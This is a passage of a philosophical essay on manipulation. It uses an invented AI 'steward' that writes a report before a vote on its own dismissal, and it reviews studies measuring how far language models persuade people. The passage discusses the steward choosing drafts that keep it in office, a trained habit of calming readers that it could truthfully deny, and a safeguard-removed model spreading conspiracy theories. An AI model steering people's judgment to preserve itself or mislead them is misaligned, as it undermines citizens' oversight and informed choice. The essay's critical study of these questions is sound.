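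The critics object to deliberate influence. According to Ivanković and Moles, the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch hold that an arrangement gives one person power over another only when somebody designs it to affect choices. A badly placed dessert may tempt a student without anyone using it to control him. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff argues that a government can decide that it is not its job to improve people's welfare by designing such arrangements. It would still influence its citizens, but it would avoid a morally suspect relationship with them.

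The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the critics with an analogy. Jones is travelling to a job interview on a subway train so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into one another. He notices a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse Jones.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that unavoidable influence makes all deliberate influence acceptable. A steward could not defend printing the line about the next flood season in large type beside a photograph of the last flood by saying that every report affects its readers. But Jones had the innocent alternative of standing still and letting the train jostle him, without knowing whom he would bump. If he could instead foresee exactly whom he would push off the train wherever he stood, including where he was standing already, he would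 have no innocent choice, and the analogy would no longer show that he should have left things alone.

### Someone who can predict every arrangement

Ivanković and Moles use a similar case for their version of the argument. Carolyn manages a single cafeteria and can reliably predict what customers will choose under each arrangement open to her, including the existing one. A customer recognises one of her techniques from a magazine and complains that she is manipulating him. Carolyn replies that she had to pick some arrangement, and that she would have known roughly what it would make people eat whichever she picked.

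Naïve Bill can't give this reply. He has spent a week at "Heuristics School" and understands the effect of only one arrangement. If he tries it out on his customers, they can fairly complain, because he could have chosen any other arrangement without knowing what it would do to them. Bill has as much control over the food as Carolyn, but she controls its effect on customers whatever she does, while he controls it only when he uses his one technique.

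The customer organises a protest, and Carolyn loses her job. The few remaining staff then happen to set out the food almost exactly as she did, without thinking about its effects. A new manager, James, who knows as much as Carolyn, sees what effects the arrangement will have and happily leaves it alone. Ivanković and Moles argue that the customer has as much or as little reason to complain about James as about Carolyn. James didn't move any of the food, but he could have changed the result and chose not to.

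Ivanković and Moles require Carolyn to have only a "fairly good idea" of the effects, and they allow her the occasional mistake. She doesn't need to predict what any particular customer will do. A casino's designer knows that most gamblers will leave with less money than they brought, without knowing who will pull which lever. A steward that wanted to win a vote would need no more than this, because only the totals count.

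If the argument works, the fact that an arrangement was left unchanged does not count in its favour. Suppose the steward inherited a template for annual reports from the last human government, and the template opens with the number of programmes that met their targets. The steward could say it had only filled in the form, but it would be in the same position as James if it knew that this opening would win votes and that another would lose them. Without a template, the steward would have no arrangement to leave unchanged, since the ten-year report does not exist until the steward writes it. Ivanković and Moles think their argument is strongest in such cases, where somebody has to create the arrangement from scratch.

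The argument doesn't justify any particular arrangement. Ivanković and Moles say it is neutral about which way Carolyn should steer people. Her customers can't fairly complain that she considered the effects, but they can still complain about which effects she chose. A steward that used the argument to defend the draft that keeps it in office would repeat Thaler and Sunstein's step from "some influence is inevitable" to "so choose the influence that does most good". That step needs a further reason, and citizens may have good grounds to reject the steward's reason when the choice concerns its own dismissal.

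People may be able to resist influence by thinking harder. The legal scholar Gregory Mitchell has pointed to evidence that simply asking people to give reasons for their choices can weaken framing effects. Ivanković and Moles answer with the example of a student called Jeff, who reads posters warning him about the layout of the cafeteria and takes them seriously for a while. Then exams and friends distract him, and he goes back to picking what he sees first. This answer is more convincing about lunch than about a vote held once in ten years, since many citizens would give such a vote some real thought. But they would be thinking about the two pages in front of them, and they might still be unable to tell what they would have thought after reading a different two.

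Ivanković and Moles concede that a society could sometimes avoid the argument's conclusion by keeping experts out of such jobs or by arranging things at random, though they think the drawbacks would often be too great. They add in a footnote that artificial intelligence might one day eliminate the role of choice architects. A steward would be more likely to take over that role.

### Is foreseeing an effect as bad as intending it?

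A steward might accept all this and still say that it never aimed to influence the votes. It might say that it put the 170 successes first because they covered most of its work, and merely foresaw that this would help it. Ivanković and Moles suggest that when someone is fairly certain of an effect, foreseeing it is morally close to intending it, at least close enough that the difference doesn't affect whether the act is permissible.

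Their evidence for this is mixed. They cite experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, in which people often judged a harm that someone had merely foreseen as if it were intended. But they add in a footnote that people usually don't judge foreseen benefits this way. So the results may show that people are quick to blame, rather than that foreseeing and intending are alike. In any case, how people use the word "intend" doesn't settle what anyone is permitted to do.

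Their example of food with added iron is more persuasive. The food would help most customers but could seriously harm those with haemochromatosis, a condition in which iron builds up in the body. A manager who knew this and displayed the food prominently would be responsible for the harm, even if she only meant to help the majority. A steward is likewise responsible for the effects that it foresees.

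Otherwise the steward could always find an innocent purpose for whatever it wanted to do. Suppose the flood happened in the eighth year. It would come near the end of a report that listed events by date, and first in one that listed them by number of deaths. Both orders are sensible, and neither refers to the vote. A steward that knew which order would win the vote could use it and truthfully say that it had followed a reasonable rule.

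But intentions still matter. Imagine two stewards that publish the same report, with the successes first, and foresee the same result. One chose that order because it thinks readers will understand the record best that way, and the other because that order will win more votes. If they had predicted that opening with the deaths would win more votes, only the second would have changed its report. Its citizens always get whichever report keeps it in office, and this matters to them even though they can't detect it by reading the report.

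Ivanković and Moles allow that an intention might matter when someone inflicts a harm as a means to something good, but they say that none of their examples is of this kind. Carolyn, for instance, does not harm her customers in order to feed them. But a well-meaning steward that slants its report in order to stay in office and prevent another flood is using the citizens' judgment as a means to a good end. If slanting the report wrongs the citizens, this is the kind of case that Ivanković and Moles set aside. So a steward can't excuse an effect by saying that it only foresaw it, but aiming at the effect may still be worse.

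### A steward cannot plead ignorance

Human writers can often say that they didn't know how their presentation would affect readers. A press officer who opens with the successes because reports usually open that way may have no idea how many votes this will change, much like the cafeteria staff who set out the food without thinking. Even an experienced campaign adviser is often closer to Bill than to Carolyn, because she trusts a few techniques but has little idea what most alternatives would do.

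A superintelligence would have no such excuse, because it could compare the effects of thousands of drafts, and of publishing late or saying nothing. If the predicted effects of two drafts differed by less than its margin of error, it would not control which side won. But if it could foresee a difference of ten percentage points between them, it could not call the result an accident.

A steward might try to avoid the problem by refusing to calculate how each draft would affect the vote. This would stop it from searching for the draft that wins, but it would still differ from Bill, who can't predict the effects, because it could predict them and has chosen not to. It would also find it hard to stop predicting its readers. To avoid misleading omissions, it has to predict what people will infer from them, and that tells it a lot about how they will vote.

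### Influence without manipulation

No version of the ten-year report could be neutral in the sense of having no influence on its readers, and a report without influence would be useless to them. But "neutral" can also mean something more modest. Sunstein, who insists that choice architecture is inevitable, says its designers can still aim to be neutral between religions, between men and women, and across political views. A steward could likewise aim to be neutral between citizens who want to keep it and those who want to dismiss it.

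Even with this aim, the steward could write several different reports. In a thousand words, it could give every programme the same space, which would leave 850 words for the successes and 150 for the failures. It could give successes and failures 500 words each. Or it could give programmes space according to how many lives they affected, and the flood might then fill a page. Someone could defend each of these rules as fair, and the steward would know which was best for its chances.

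Some reports are still less slanted than others, and people can compare their fairness without first agreeing on a perfectly neutral one. None of the three rules would justify leaving out the six weeks of silence or printing the date of the next flood season in large type. The clearer version of the cancer figures was better than the running totals, whichever treatment it led people to choose, because fewer readers misunderstood it.

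A report can also lack neutrality without manipulating its readers. If every presentation that wasn't neutral were manipulative, a doctor could not tell a patient about an operation without manipulating her, since the doctor must give either the survival rate or the death rate first. "Manipulation" would then describe all communication and be useless as a criticism. Some influence even helps people judge well. When a writer mentions successes because the success rate is unusually good, readers who infer this become better informed. Rational persuasion also takes a side openly without manipulating anyone.

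A report can manipulate voters without favouring one side. Suppose the steward frightened half the voters with pictures of the flood and flattered the other half by telling them they had been wise to trust it so far. If the two effects cancelled out, the result of the vote would be the same as if the steward had published nothing. Judged by its effect on the vote, the report would be as neutral as possible, even though it had manipulated everyone who read it.

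## What separates manipulation from persuasion, and does the line hold for a superintelligence?

Most people can distinguish a report that frightens or flatters its readers from one that gives them a good argument, but philosophers have not agreed on what the difference is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why manipulation can't be defined as influence that bypasses a person's reason. Subliminal advertising would fit that definition if it were as powerful as people imagine, but guilt trips and peer pressure would not, because their victims still think about what to do. A looser definition, which counts any influence that works by something other than reasons, is too broad. It would include dressing up for a job interview and asking a bully to imagine being on the receiving end.

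The main accounts fall between these two. One act from the invented ten-year report shows where they differ. Suppose the steward opens with the 170 successes because it predicts that this will calm readers before they reach the flood. Everything in the report is true, and the second page gives the 40 deaths and the six weeks of silence.

### Influence that people do not notice

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weak points in how she decides. They consider an influence covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it.

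This explains why people feel like puppets when they find out that someone has manipulated them. It also separates manipulation from coercion and persuasion, since a robber with a gun and a colleague with an argument both need their target to understand what they want. It fits framing effects well too, because few people notice when wording has influenced them.

But some manipulation is done openly. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her how sick with fear her parents will be, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Janice can see what Mike is doing, and it works anyway. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would say that Mike did not manipulate her. On their view, he coerced her if she couldn't resist the guilt, and she simply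 acted on a bad reason if she could. This is hard to accept, since giving someone a bad reason because it will work is close to what most people mean by manipulation.

Klenk also objects that this account makes manipulation depend on the victim. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride, and the buyer sees through him. If manipulation has to stay hidden, the salesman has not manipulated anyone, though he did what he would have done to a less alert customer. The account also suggests that victims could prevent manipulation by paying more attention, which might encourage governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. Its defenders could reply that trying to hide an influence is enough, but Klenk notes that Susser and colleagues reject this.

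Other philosophers say that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. This account fits a flatterer, but not a teenager who manipulates her parents by openly nagging them for a new phone.

### Influence that works against a person's reasons

Perhaps manipulation differs from persuasion in how it affects a person's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several accounts of this kind. Jason Hanna (2015) suggests that manipulation uses nonrational means that make someone deliberate worse. Massimo Renzo (2025) holds that to manipulate someone is to intentionally interfere with her efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason.

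On these accounts, a frightening picture about smoking need not be manipulative, because smokers have good reason to be afraid and the picture may help them feel that fear. Renzo's version also counts it as manipulation when a well-meaning steward tricks citizens into the right verdict, since they would then reach it for the wrong reason.

Moti Gorin (2018) argues instead that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if it doesn't impair anyone's reasoning. A politician might give voters a sound argument for building a bridge, but only because the argument did well in focus groups. He would have used an unsound one if that had done better. His voters reason well, so he wouldn't be a manipulator on Hanna's account, but he seems to be one on Gorin's.

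All three have difficulty saying which reasons matter. Suppose a citizen's sister drowned in the flood. The citizen may have strong personal reasons to dismiss the steward, while the good of the country gives her reasons to keep it. A report that drew her attention to one set of reasons would draw it away from the other, and we can't say whether the report interfered with her reasoning until we know which set she ought to follow.

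### Trickery and mistakes

A third approach treats manipulation as a broader kind of deception. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of them. On his account, beliefs should be true, attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. Claudia Mills (1995) describes the manipulator as passing off bad reasons as good ones. Barnhill (2014) adds the condition that the victim falls short in a way that typically goes against their own interests, or probably does in this case.

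The model case is Shakespeare's Iago, who gives Othello not only false beliefs but also unjustified suspicions and jealousy. The approach is useful for judging reports that contain only true statements, because it covers faulty attention as well as faulty belief. A report could give every fact about the flood and still manipulate its readers by getting them to dwell on something trivial.

Philosophers disagree about whether the manipulator's own opinion (Noggle and Mills) or the truth (Hanna) determines what counts as faulty. Suppose the steward sincerely but wrongly thinks the 40 deaths don't call for alarm, so it calms its readers. Noggle and Mills would call this an honest error, and Hanna would call it manipulation. A superintelligence might rarely be wrong about facts, but how alarmed people should be about 40 deaths is partly a question of values.

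*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) discusses a hard case from political advertising, an ad from the 1964 US presidential election in which a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion. The ad insinuated that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. Noggle finds it hard to see anything deceptive in this appeal to fear, although people often cite it as a clear example of manipulation. The broader account can count the ad as manipulative only if the fear was excessive, which Goldwater's opponents would have denied.

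Nagging and emotional blackmail don't seem to involve trickery, so some philosophers add a separate category of manipulation by pressure that falls short of coercion. A report that people can stop reading puts little pressure on them.

In a 2025 book, Noggle tries to cover both trickery and pressure by defining manipulation as getting someone to make a mistake. The mistake may be a false belief, an unsuitable emotion, or an act against one's own better judgment. Gorin gives the example of an employee who openly tempts a rival, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again so that she will miss a promotion. She knows all along that she shouldn't drink and isn't deceived about his motives, so her mistake is to give in. But pressure may not always lead to a mistake. A parent who buys a phone to stop a month of nagging may have made a sensible trade, yet the nagging still looks manipulative.

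### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk traces the fault in manipulation to the manipulator's attitude. Someone manipulates when he tries to make a person do, think or feel something without caring whether his method will show her any reasons she has for it. We can test for this by asking whether he would have used the same method if it had shown her no reasons. Suppose a meditation app sends its users reminders. The designers are not manipulating anyone if they chose reminders to show people why a pause would do them good, but they are if they would have sent reminders that didn't show this, just to keep people using the app.

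This handles both Janice's father, who doesn't hide what he is doing, and the salesman whose customer sees through him. It also implies that good intentions don't rule out manipulation. Klenk distinguishes between caring whether people have reasons and caring whether one's method reveals those reasons. A parent may know that a child has excellent reasons to go to bed and still use whatever trick gets her there. A steward could correctly believe that the citizens have good reasons to keep it, and then choose its opening only because it works. On Klenk's account that is manipulation, even if the steward is right about everything.

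The usual objection is that this makes nearly all parents and shopkeepers manipulators. Klenk accepts this but replies that manipulation is not by definition bad. That is consistent, but it means that someone who shows the steward manipulated its readers must still show that the manipulation wronged them.

### A concept without sharp edges

Each of these definitions has counterexamples, and some philosophers suspect that every definition will. Political uses of the word make it even harder to define. Noggle points out that people also use "manipulation" for redrawing electoral districts and for arranging a series of votes to get the result one wants. Neither has to change anybody's mind. A steward could do something similar by choosing the date of the vote, even if its report was fair.

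Shlomo Cohen (2025) argues that manipulation is a cluster concept, with clear cases at the centre and no definite boundary. The metaphor of operating a person like a machine connects the cases. Several features make the metaphor more fitting, such as getting into someone's head, exploiting her psychological weaknesses, concealing what one is doing, and departing from what people would expect in the situation. None of these is required, and most come in degrees.

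This fits the way people talk, but it helps least with the cases that are hardest to judge, such as the steward's opening. That opening relies on a prediction about readers' feelings, and its purpose is unstated, but readers also expect reports to begin with good news.

Barnhill has since suggested that in practical matters we should worry less about how to define manipulation and ask which feature of an influence people object to, and whether it is really a problem. This is good advice for citizens, who could object to a steward's secrecy or use of fear without first proving that either was manipulation.

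| Account | Is the calming opening manipulation? (invented case) |
|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Yes, unless readers can easily tell why the successes come first |
| Interference with reasoning (Hanna, Renzo) | Yes, if the steward uses the calm to make readers weigh the flood badly |
| Failure to track reasons (Gorin) | Yes, if the steward would have used any opening that calmed readers |
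| Trickery (Noggle 1996, Mills, Barnhill) | Yes, if the flood deserves more alarm or attention than calm readers will give it |
| Induced mistake (Noggle 2025) | Yes in the same case, and also if calm readers vote against their own better judgment |
| Carelessness (Klenk) | Yes, if the steward did not care whether the opening helped readers see their reasons |
| Cluster concept (Cohen) | To some degree |

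Several of these verdicts depend on how calm affects readers. Frightened readers might stop at the flood and vote on that alone, in which case calm would help them weigh the whole record. Or calm readers might skim the second page and miss the six weeks. Probably some readers would do each. Since everyone gets the same report, an opening that helped most readers judge well could still mislead the rest, and a superintelligence would know roughly how many people it was misleading.

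### Can manipulation be justified?

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. In another case, a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Most people would probably excuse the friend but still think it better if he had found another way. This suggests there is usually a moral reason against manipulation, which stronger reasons can outweigh. Cohen goes further, arguing that manipulation is not even typically bad, because people use mild forms of it all the time to put one another at ease.

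A steward that expected people to drown if it lost office might appeal to these cases, but its situation differs from both. The interrogator has run out of time and arguments, while the steward could openly make its case to voters about the flood defences. The friend is helping a woman carry out a decision she has already made for herself, while the citizens have not yet made theirs.

### Does a manipulator need intentions?

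On most of these accounts, a manipulator has an aim. Whether a machine can have aims is controversial, so it might seem that only the people behind a machine can manipulate.

Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) summarises a reply to this by Jessica Pepp and colleagues. They imagine an Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to show people videos and advertisements that interest them, as measured by viewing time and clicks. The algorithm ends up showing extreme right-wing propaganda and advertisements for guns. Some viewers are disgusted but can't look away. The engineer never intended this, so if anything has manipulated these viewers, it seems to be the algorithm.

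One response is to drop intentions from the definition and say that anything manipulates people if it influences them in a way that bypasses their rational decision-making. But that definition would count some accidents as manipulation. Suppose Daniel, who has been sober for three months, sees a stranger at dinner who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with, and he suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has bypassed his reasoning without manipulating him. Pepp and colleagues therefore add a condition: the feature that influences people must be there partly because it tends to influence them in this way. The algorithm shows propaganda because propaganda keeps people watching, whereas the stranger's resemblance to Daniel's ex-partner is a coincidence.

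Their condition matters for a steward whose habits come from training. Suppose its developers rewarded drafts that readers liked, and readers liked drafts that calmed them. The steward might now open every report with good news without predicting anything about the vote. If the habit bypasses readers' reasoning, it counts as manipulation, since it survived because of its effect on readers. Asking the steward about its intentions would not reveal this, because it could truthfully deny any plan to calm people.

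Tarsney removes even the condition about origins. He defines a statement as manipulative if it tends to move people away from the choices they would endorse under favourable conditions, regardless of what produced the statement. A system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian is dangerous whatever goes on inside it. This definition suits a regulator, who needs to prevent harm but need not assign blame. It is less suitable for accusing someone, because an honest writer's bad explanation could also count as manipulative.

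The definitions are easier to apply to the steward in the main example. It predicts how readers will react and chooses its opening based on that prediction, which is close enough to having an aim. Klenk suspected that machines could not avoid manipulating people, because most machines could not grasp what a reason is, but a superintelligence would be able to.

### Do explaining and manipulating differ at all?

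Stuart Armstrong concludes that no boundary separates manipulation from explanation, because even a well-meaning AI must simplify, omit and emphasise, and a clever manipulator can do the same without lying. The only difference he can find is whether the listener understands the situation better afterwards. Better understanding is hard to measure, and an AI rewarded for producing it would be trying to put people into a particular state of mind, which already sounds like manipulation.

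The first part of Armstrong's argument shows only that we can't identify manipulation by listing techniques such as omission and emphasis, which most of the accounts above don't try to do. All mapmakers, for example, leave things out. One paid by a hotel might leave out the street where its rival stands, while an honest one leaves out streets that few visitors need. Someone who saw only one of the maps might not be able to tell which kind she had, but the two mapmakers followed different rules in deciding what to omit.

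The worry about states of mind is also too broad. Teachers try to change what their students think and test whether they have succeeded, but we don't usually call this manipulation. A teacher wants her students to be able to work things out, including things she hasn't told them and might not like. A steward would be trying to change readers' minds in the same sense if it wanted them to understand its record, but not if it wanted them to vote for it.

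Armstrong argues that even teaching depends on values. Some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination, and a better understanding of the world tends to change what people care about, often making them more individualist and less attached to tradition. So he doubts that anyone could define non-manipulative explanation without relying on some human values. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that explanation and manipulation are the same. Judging whether a trial was fair also requires values, yet people with quite different politics can agree that a judge who took a bribe was unfair.

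It may be easier to define a good explanation than to list every bad way of influencing people. Computer security engineers similarly block all programs except approved ones, because a list of harmful programs would never be complete. A steward could be required to show that each feature of its report helped readers understand something they needed to know. The large type for the next flood season would probably fail that test. But the test would not settle whether the successes or the deaths should come first, since each order helps readers understand something.

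### Why vague boundaries used to be good enough

Armstrong accepts that extreme manipulation differs from explanation, and that banning particular practices could help. Many useful distinctions have clear cases but no exact boundary. Nobody can say exactly when a hill becomes a mountain, but Everest is a mountain. So the vague boundary between manipulation and explanation doesn't excuse a steward that terrifies its voters.

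Among people, it has usually been enough to rule out the extremes. One reason is that human minds are roughly equal, as Tarsney described in connection with advertising. Another, he adds, is that people expect some mild deception from one another and know how to allow for it. When a lawyer says she is confident of her client's innocence, the jury discounts it. Jurors' instincts about people come from a lifetime of dealing with them and from a culture that has studied human motives for thousands of years, but they have no such experience with AI systems.

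Without this rough equality, the doubtful cases matter more. A superintelligence could discard every clearly manipulative draft and still find an opening that decided the election, even if that opening was no worse in kind than one a human press officer would write. A ban on extreme manipulation would not prevent this, because the opening would not be extreme.

Competition might not help much either. Tarsney points out that one political party could gain a large advantage by getting a better system a few months before its rivals. People also tend to stop checking systems that usually serve them well. He says he trusts his navigation app so blindly that it could easily send him past particular billboards. For these reasons he thinks AI systems should meet stricter standards than people do, including for behaviour we would hardly call deceptive in a human.

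### Does the idea survive perfect prediction?

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, raises a deeper doubt in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He argues that our idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will.

A person's desires depend on her upbringing, her surroundings and even the hormones that make her hungry. But we can't predict other people in detail, so we imagine that each of them has an inner self whose wishes start their actions and which nothing else controls. We then trace events back to these selves. If Bob lies to a woman about what a button does, and she presses it, we say that the press really came from Bob, and this is what we mean when we say he manipulated her. The better someone can model a person, the more of the causes behind her desires he can see, and the less sense it makes to ask whether a decision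 was truly hers or came from outside. Byrnes compares this to balancing a pile of rocks, where nobody asks whether the rocks are getting to express themselves.

Byrnes also notices that we tend to call influence "counsel" when we approve of it and "manipulation" when we don't. People who become very good at influencing others usually think of themselves as inspiring leaders rather than manipulators. An AI that wanted to avoid manipulation, but also wanted something else from people, might steer them gradually and see each step as helpful advice. So citizens would have little reason to trust a steward's own judgment that it was not manipulating them.

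The argument about free will is less convincing. A thermometer may show a high reading because the room is hot or because somebody is holding a match under the bulb. Both readings have a complete physical explanation, and a perfect predictor would foresee both, but only the first is evidence of the room's temperature. Similarly, a citizen's vote may depend on how the steward has governed or on the size of the type in the report. We can draw this distinction without supposing that she has an uncaused will. A speaker who could model her perfectly could draw it better than we can, because he would know which features of the report her vote depended on.

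But a citizen, unlike a thermometer, also has to decide what she cares about. Byrnes's argument is stronger here. Someone brainwashed into wanting nothing but paperclips might make them very intelligently and respond well to all the reasons she now had. We can't explain what went wrong if we take her present desires for granted. Nor can we simply forbid an AI to change what people want, since learning ordinary facts does that every day. Byrnes cites Max Harms, who proposed penalising an AI for any change in people's values compared with what they would have been if it had done nothing. Harms admits that this would discourage even a harmless conversation about the history of philosophy.

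John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied to Byrnes that a natural idea of non-manipulation probably exists. A general intelligence solves large problems by dividing them into smaller ones, perhaps handing each to a different part of itself. If each part could take over the others to serve its own task, the whole system would be useless for anything complicated. So any mind that works must somehow stop its parts from manipulating one another, and different minds might arrive at the same solution.

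Byrnes doubts that minds have separate parts of this kind. Someone drying a sweater for an evening out doesn't shrink it on the hottest setting, because she keeps the evening in mind. Wentworth answers that people sometimes get absorbed in a small task and forget what it was for. He also admits that his argument doesn't identify what the natural idea would be. Even if he is right, the parts of one mind serve a common purpose, and voters and their government may not. A rule that keeps a mind from working against itself might not help a steward decide whether to put the successes or the flood first.

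### When could a steward that foresees everything be innocent?

None of the main accounts treats foresight as manipulative in itself. Cohen's comes closest, because predicting people's reactions and acting on the prediction is a lot like operating a machine. On Cohen's view, a steward could be more or less manipulative, but it might never be entirely free of manipulation.

On the hidden-influence account, the steward isn't manipulating readers if they can easily see how its presentation affects them. It could print a note saying that the successes come first to keep people calm. The opening would probably still calm many readers, so the steward could disclose simple devices like this one and lose little. The condition would be much harder to meet for an arrangement that worked for reasons no human could follow, and the steward would have to give up such arrangements even if they were harmless.

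Hanna, Renzo and Noggle would let the steward predict every vote, as long as it didn't use its report to make readers reason badly or fall into error. Klenk would also require it to care whether its method shows readers their reasons, and to be willing to drop the calming opening if that stopped showing them. Human writers often don't know whether they would have dropped such an opening. A steward that can compare thousands of drafts could find out whether it would, but citizens would have to take its word for the answer.

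These conditions still let the steward choose among fair drafts by how many votes each would win. Suppose it writes a thousand drafts and throws away 990 because each would mislead somebody or hide a reason that matters. The remaining ten are equally clear and fair. It predicts that they would win it between 46 and 54 per cent of the vote, and it publishes the one it expects to win 54 per cent.

By Klenk's account, the steward does not seem to have manipulated anyone, because it cared about showing readers their reasons and rejected every draft that did not. It did not manipulate anyone by Noggle's accounts either, because no reader has made a mistake. Gorin might object that the final choice among the ten drafts did not track anyone's reasons. Susser and colleagues would object if the steward kept that choice secret, but not if it published its method along with the report. By most of these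 definitions, the steward would then have chosen the winner of the election without manipulating any voter.

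## How far can present AI systems move opinion, and do they do it with facts?

In an example with invented figures, a steward that picks whichever of ten fair drafts wins the most votes gains eight percentage points over the worst draft. Researchers have measured how far today's AI systems, mainly the language models behind chatbots, can shift people's opinions, and some have also tested which methods cause the shift.

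### Against expert humans

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders who could earn money by persuading. Each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. These conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations.

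The researchers recruited some of the human persuaders through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research. The 19 professional canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The best performers in each group won prizes of up to £1,000.

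| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems shifted opinion by about 13 or 14 points. In coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which may have been chance. The most persuasive individual, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI average.

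The fourth experiment tested whether AI could change people's behavior as well as their survey answers. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with a non-political chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and one with an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

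### Why more claims persuade more people

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each. The AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness.

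Thirteen groups are not many, and shorter messages differ from longer ones in more than their number of claims. But a much larger study supports the same conclusion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models followed randomly assigned instructions as they discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than models given only that basic instruction. Giving models personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average.

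One of the 2025 methods resembles the steward's choice among drafts. A language model wrote at least 12 versions of each reply, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion, picked the version with the largest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of freely available models, but only about 0.6 points for leading commercial models. The commercial models' drafts may have been too similar for the choice to matter much. A steward might gain more, because it could compare more varied drafts and predict their effects better.

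### Persuasive models and false claims

Many of the models' claims were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims from the 2025 experiments with an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals. It rated 81 per cent of the claims accurate. Changes that made the models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Newer models were not always more accurate. In one experiment, more than 30 per cent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 points more than for GPT-3.5, which was over two years older.

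But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, whose staff worked on the study, also warns that the findings do not imply that inaccurate claims persuade better. Perhaps a model that has to make so many claims runs out of accurate ones. If so, a steward that knew far more could make just as many claims without the errors and without being less persuasive.

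Listeners in the 2026 contest with experts were poor judges of accuracy. Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, but the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether the listener thought the other side had made things up. False claims were also as closely linked as true ones to listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

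### What happens when AI may use only true claims

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested whether the truth has an advantage in persuasion in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. Three of the four experiments used GPT-4o and differed in what the researchers allowed it to do.

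| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory (points out of 100) | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, lying allowed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard version, lying allowed | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard version, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

When the model was allowed to lie, it was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them. Participants rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted a theory than when it debunked one. Telling the model to be accurate removed most of its power to promote theories but barely changed its power to debunk them.

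Part of the drop came from the about 15 per cent of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory as the researchers had asked, often because the accurate facts it presented led it to argue against the theory instead. When it did argue for the theory, it had 64 per cent of the standard version's effect. Costello and colleagues think it did this by paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, as the land buyers did to sellers. Even in the most accurate quarter of these conversations, belief in the theory rose by about 5 points.

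A rule requiring accuracy would probably restrain a steward less than it restrained GPT-4o. Few facts support a false conspiracy theory, so a model limited to the truth soon has few arguments left for it. The steward in the invented case has 170 real successes and 30 real failures to draw on, and could argue at length for either verdict without a false sentence. A fact-checker also couldn't mark a recommendation like "You should keep the steward" as false.

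The experiments also tested whether a second conversation could correct the false claims made by the version without safeguards after it had promoted a theory. Rebutting the claims one by one lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This is a strong effect, but the correction came immediately and addressed specific false claims. Correcting a slanted but accurate report would require supplying the facts it left out, and citizens might have no other source for them.

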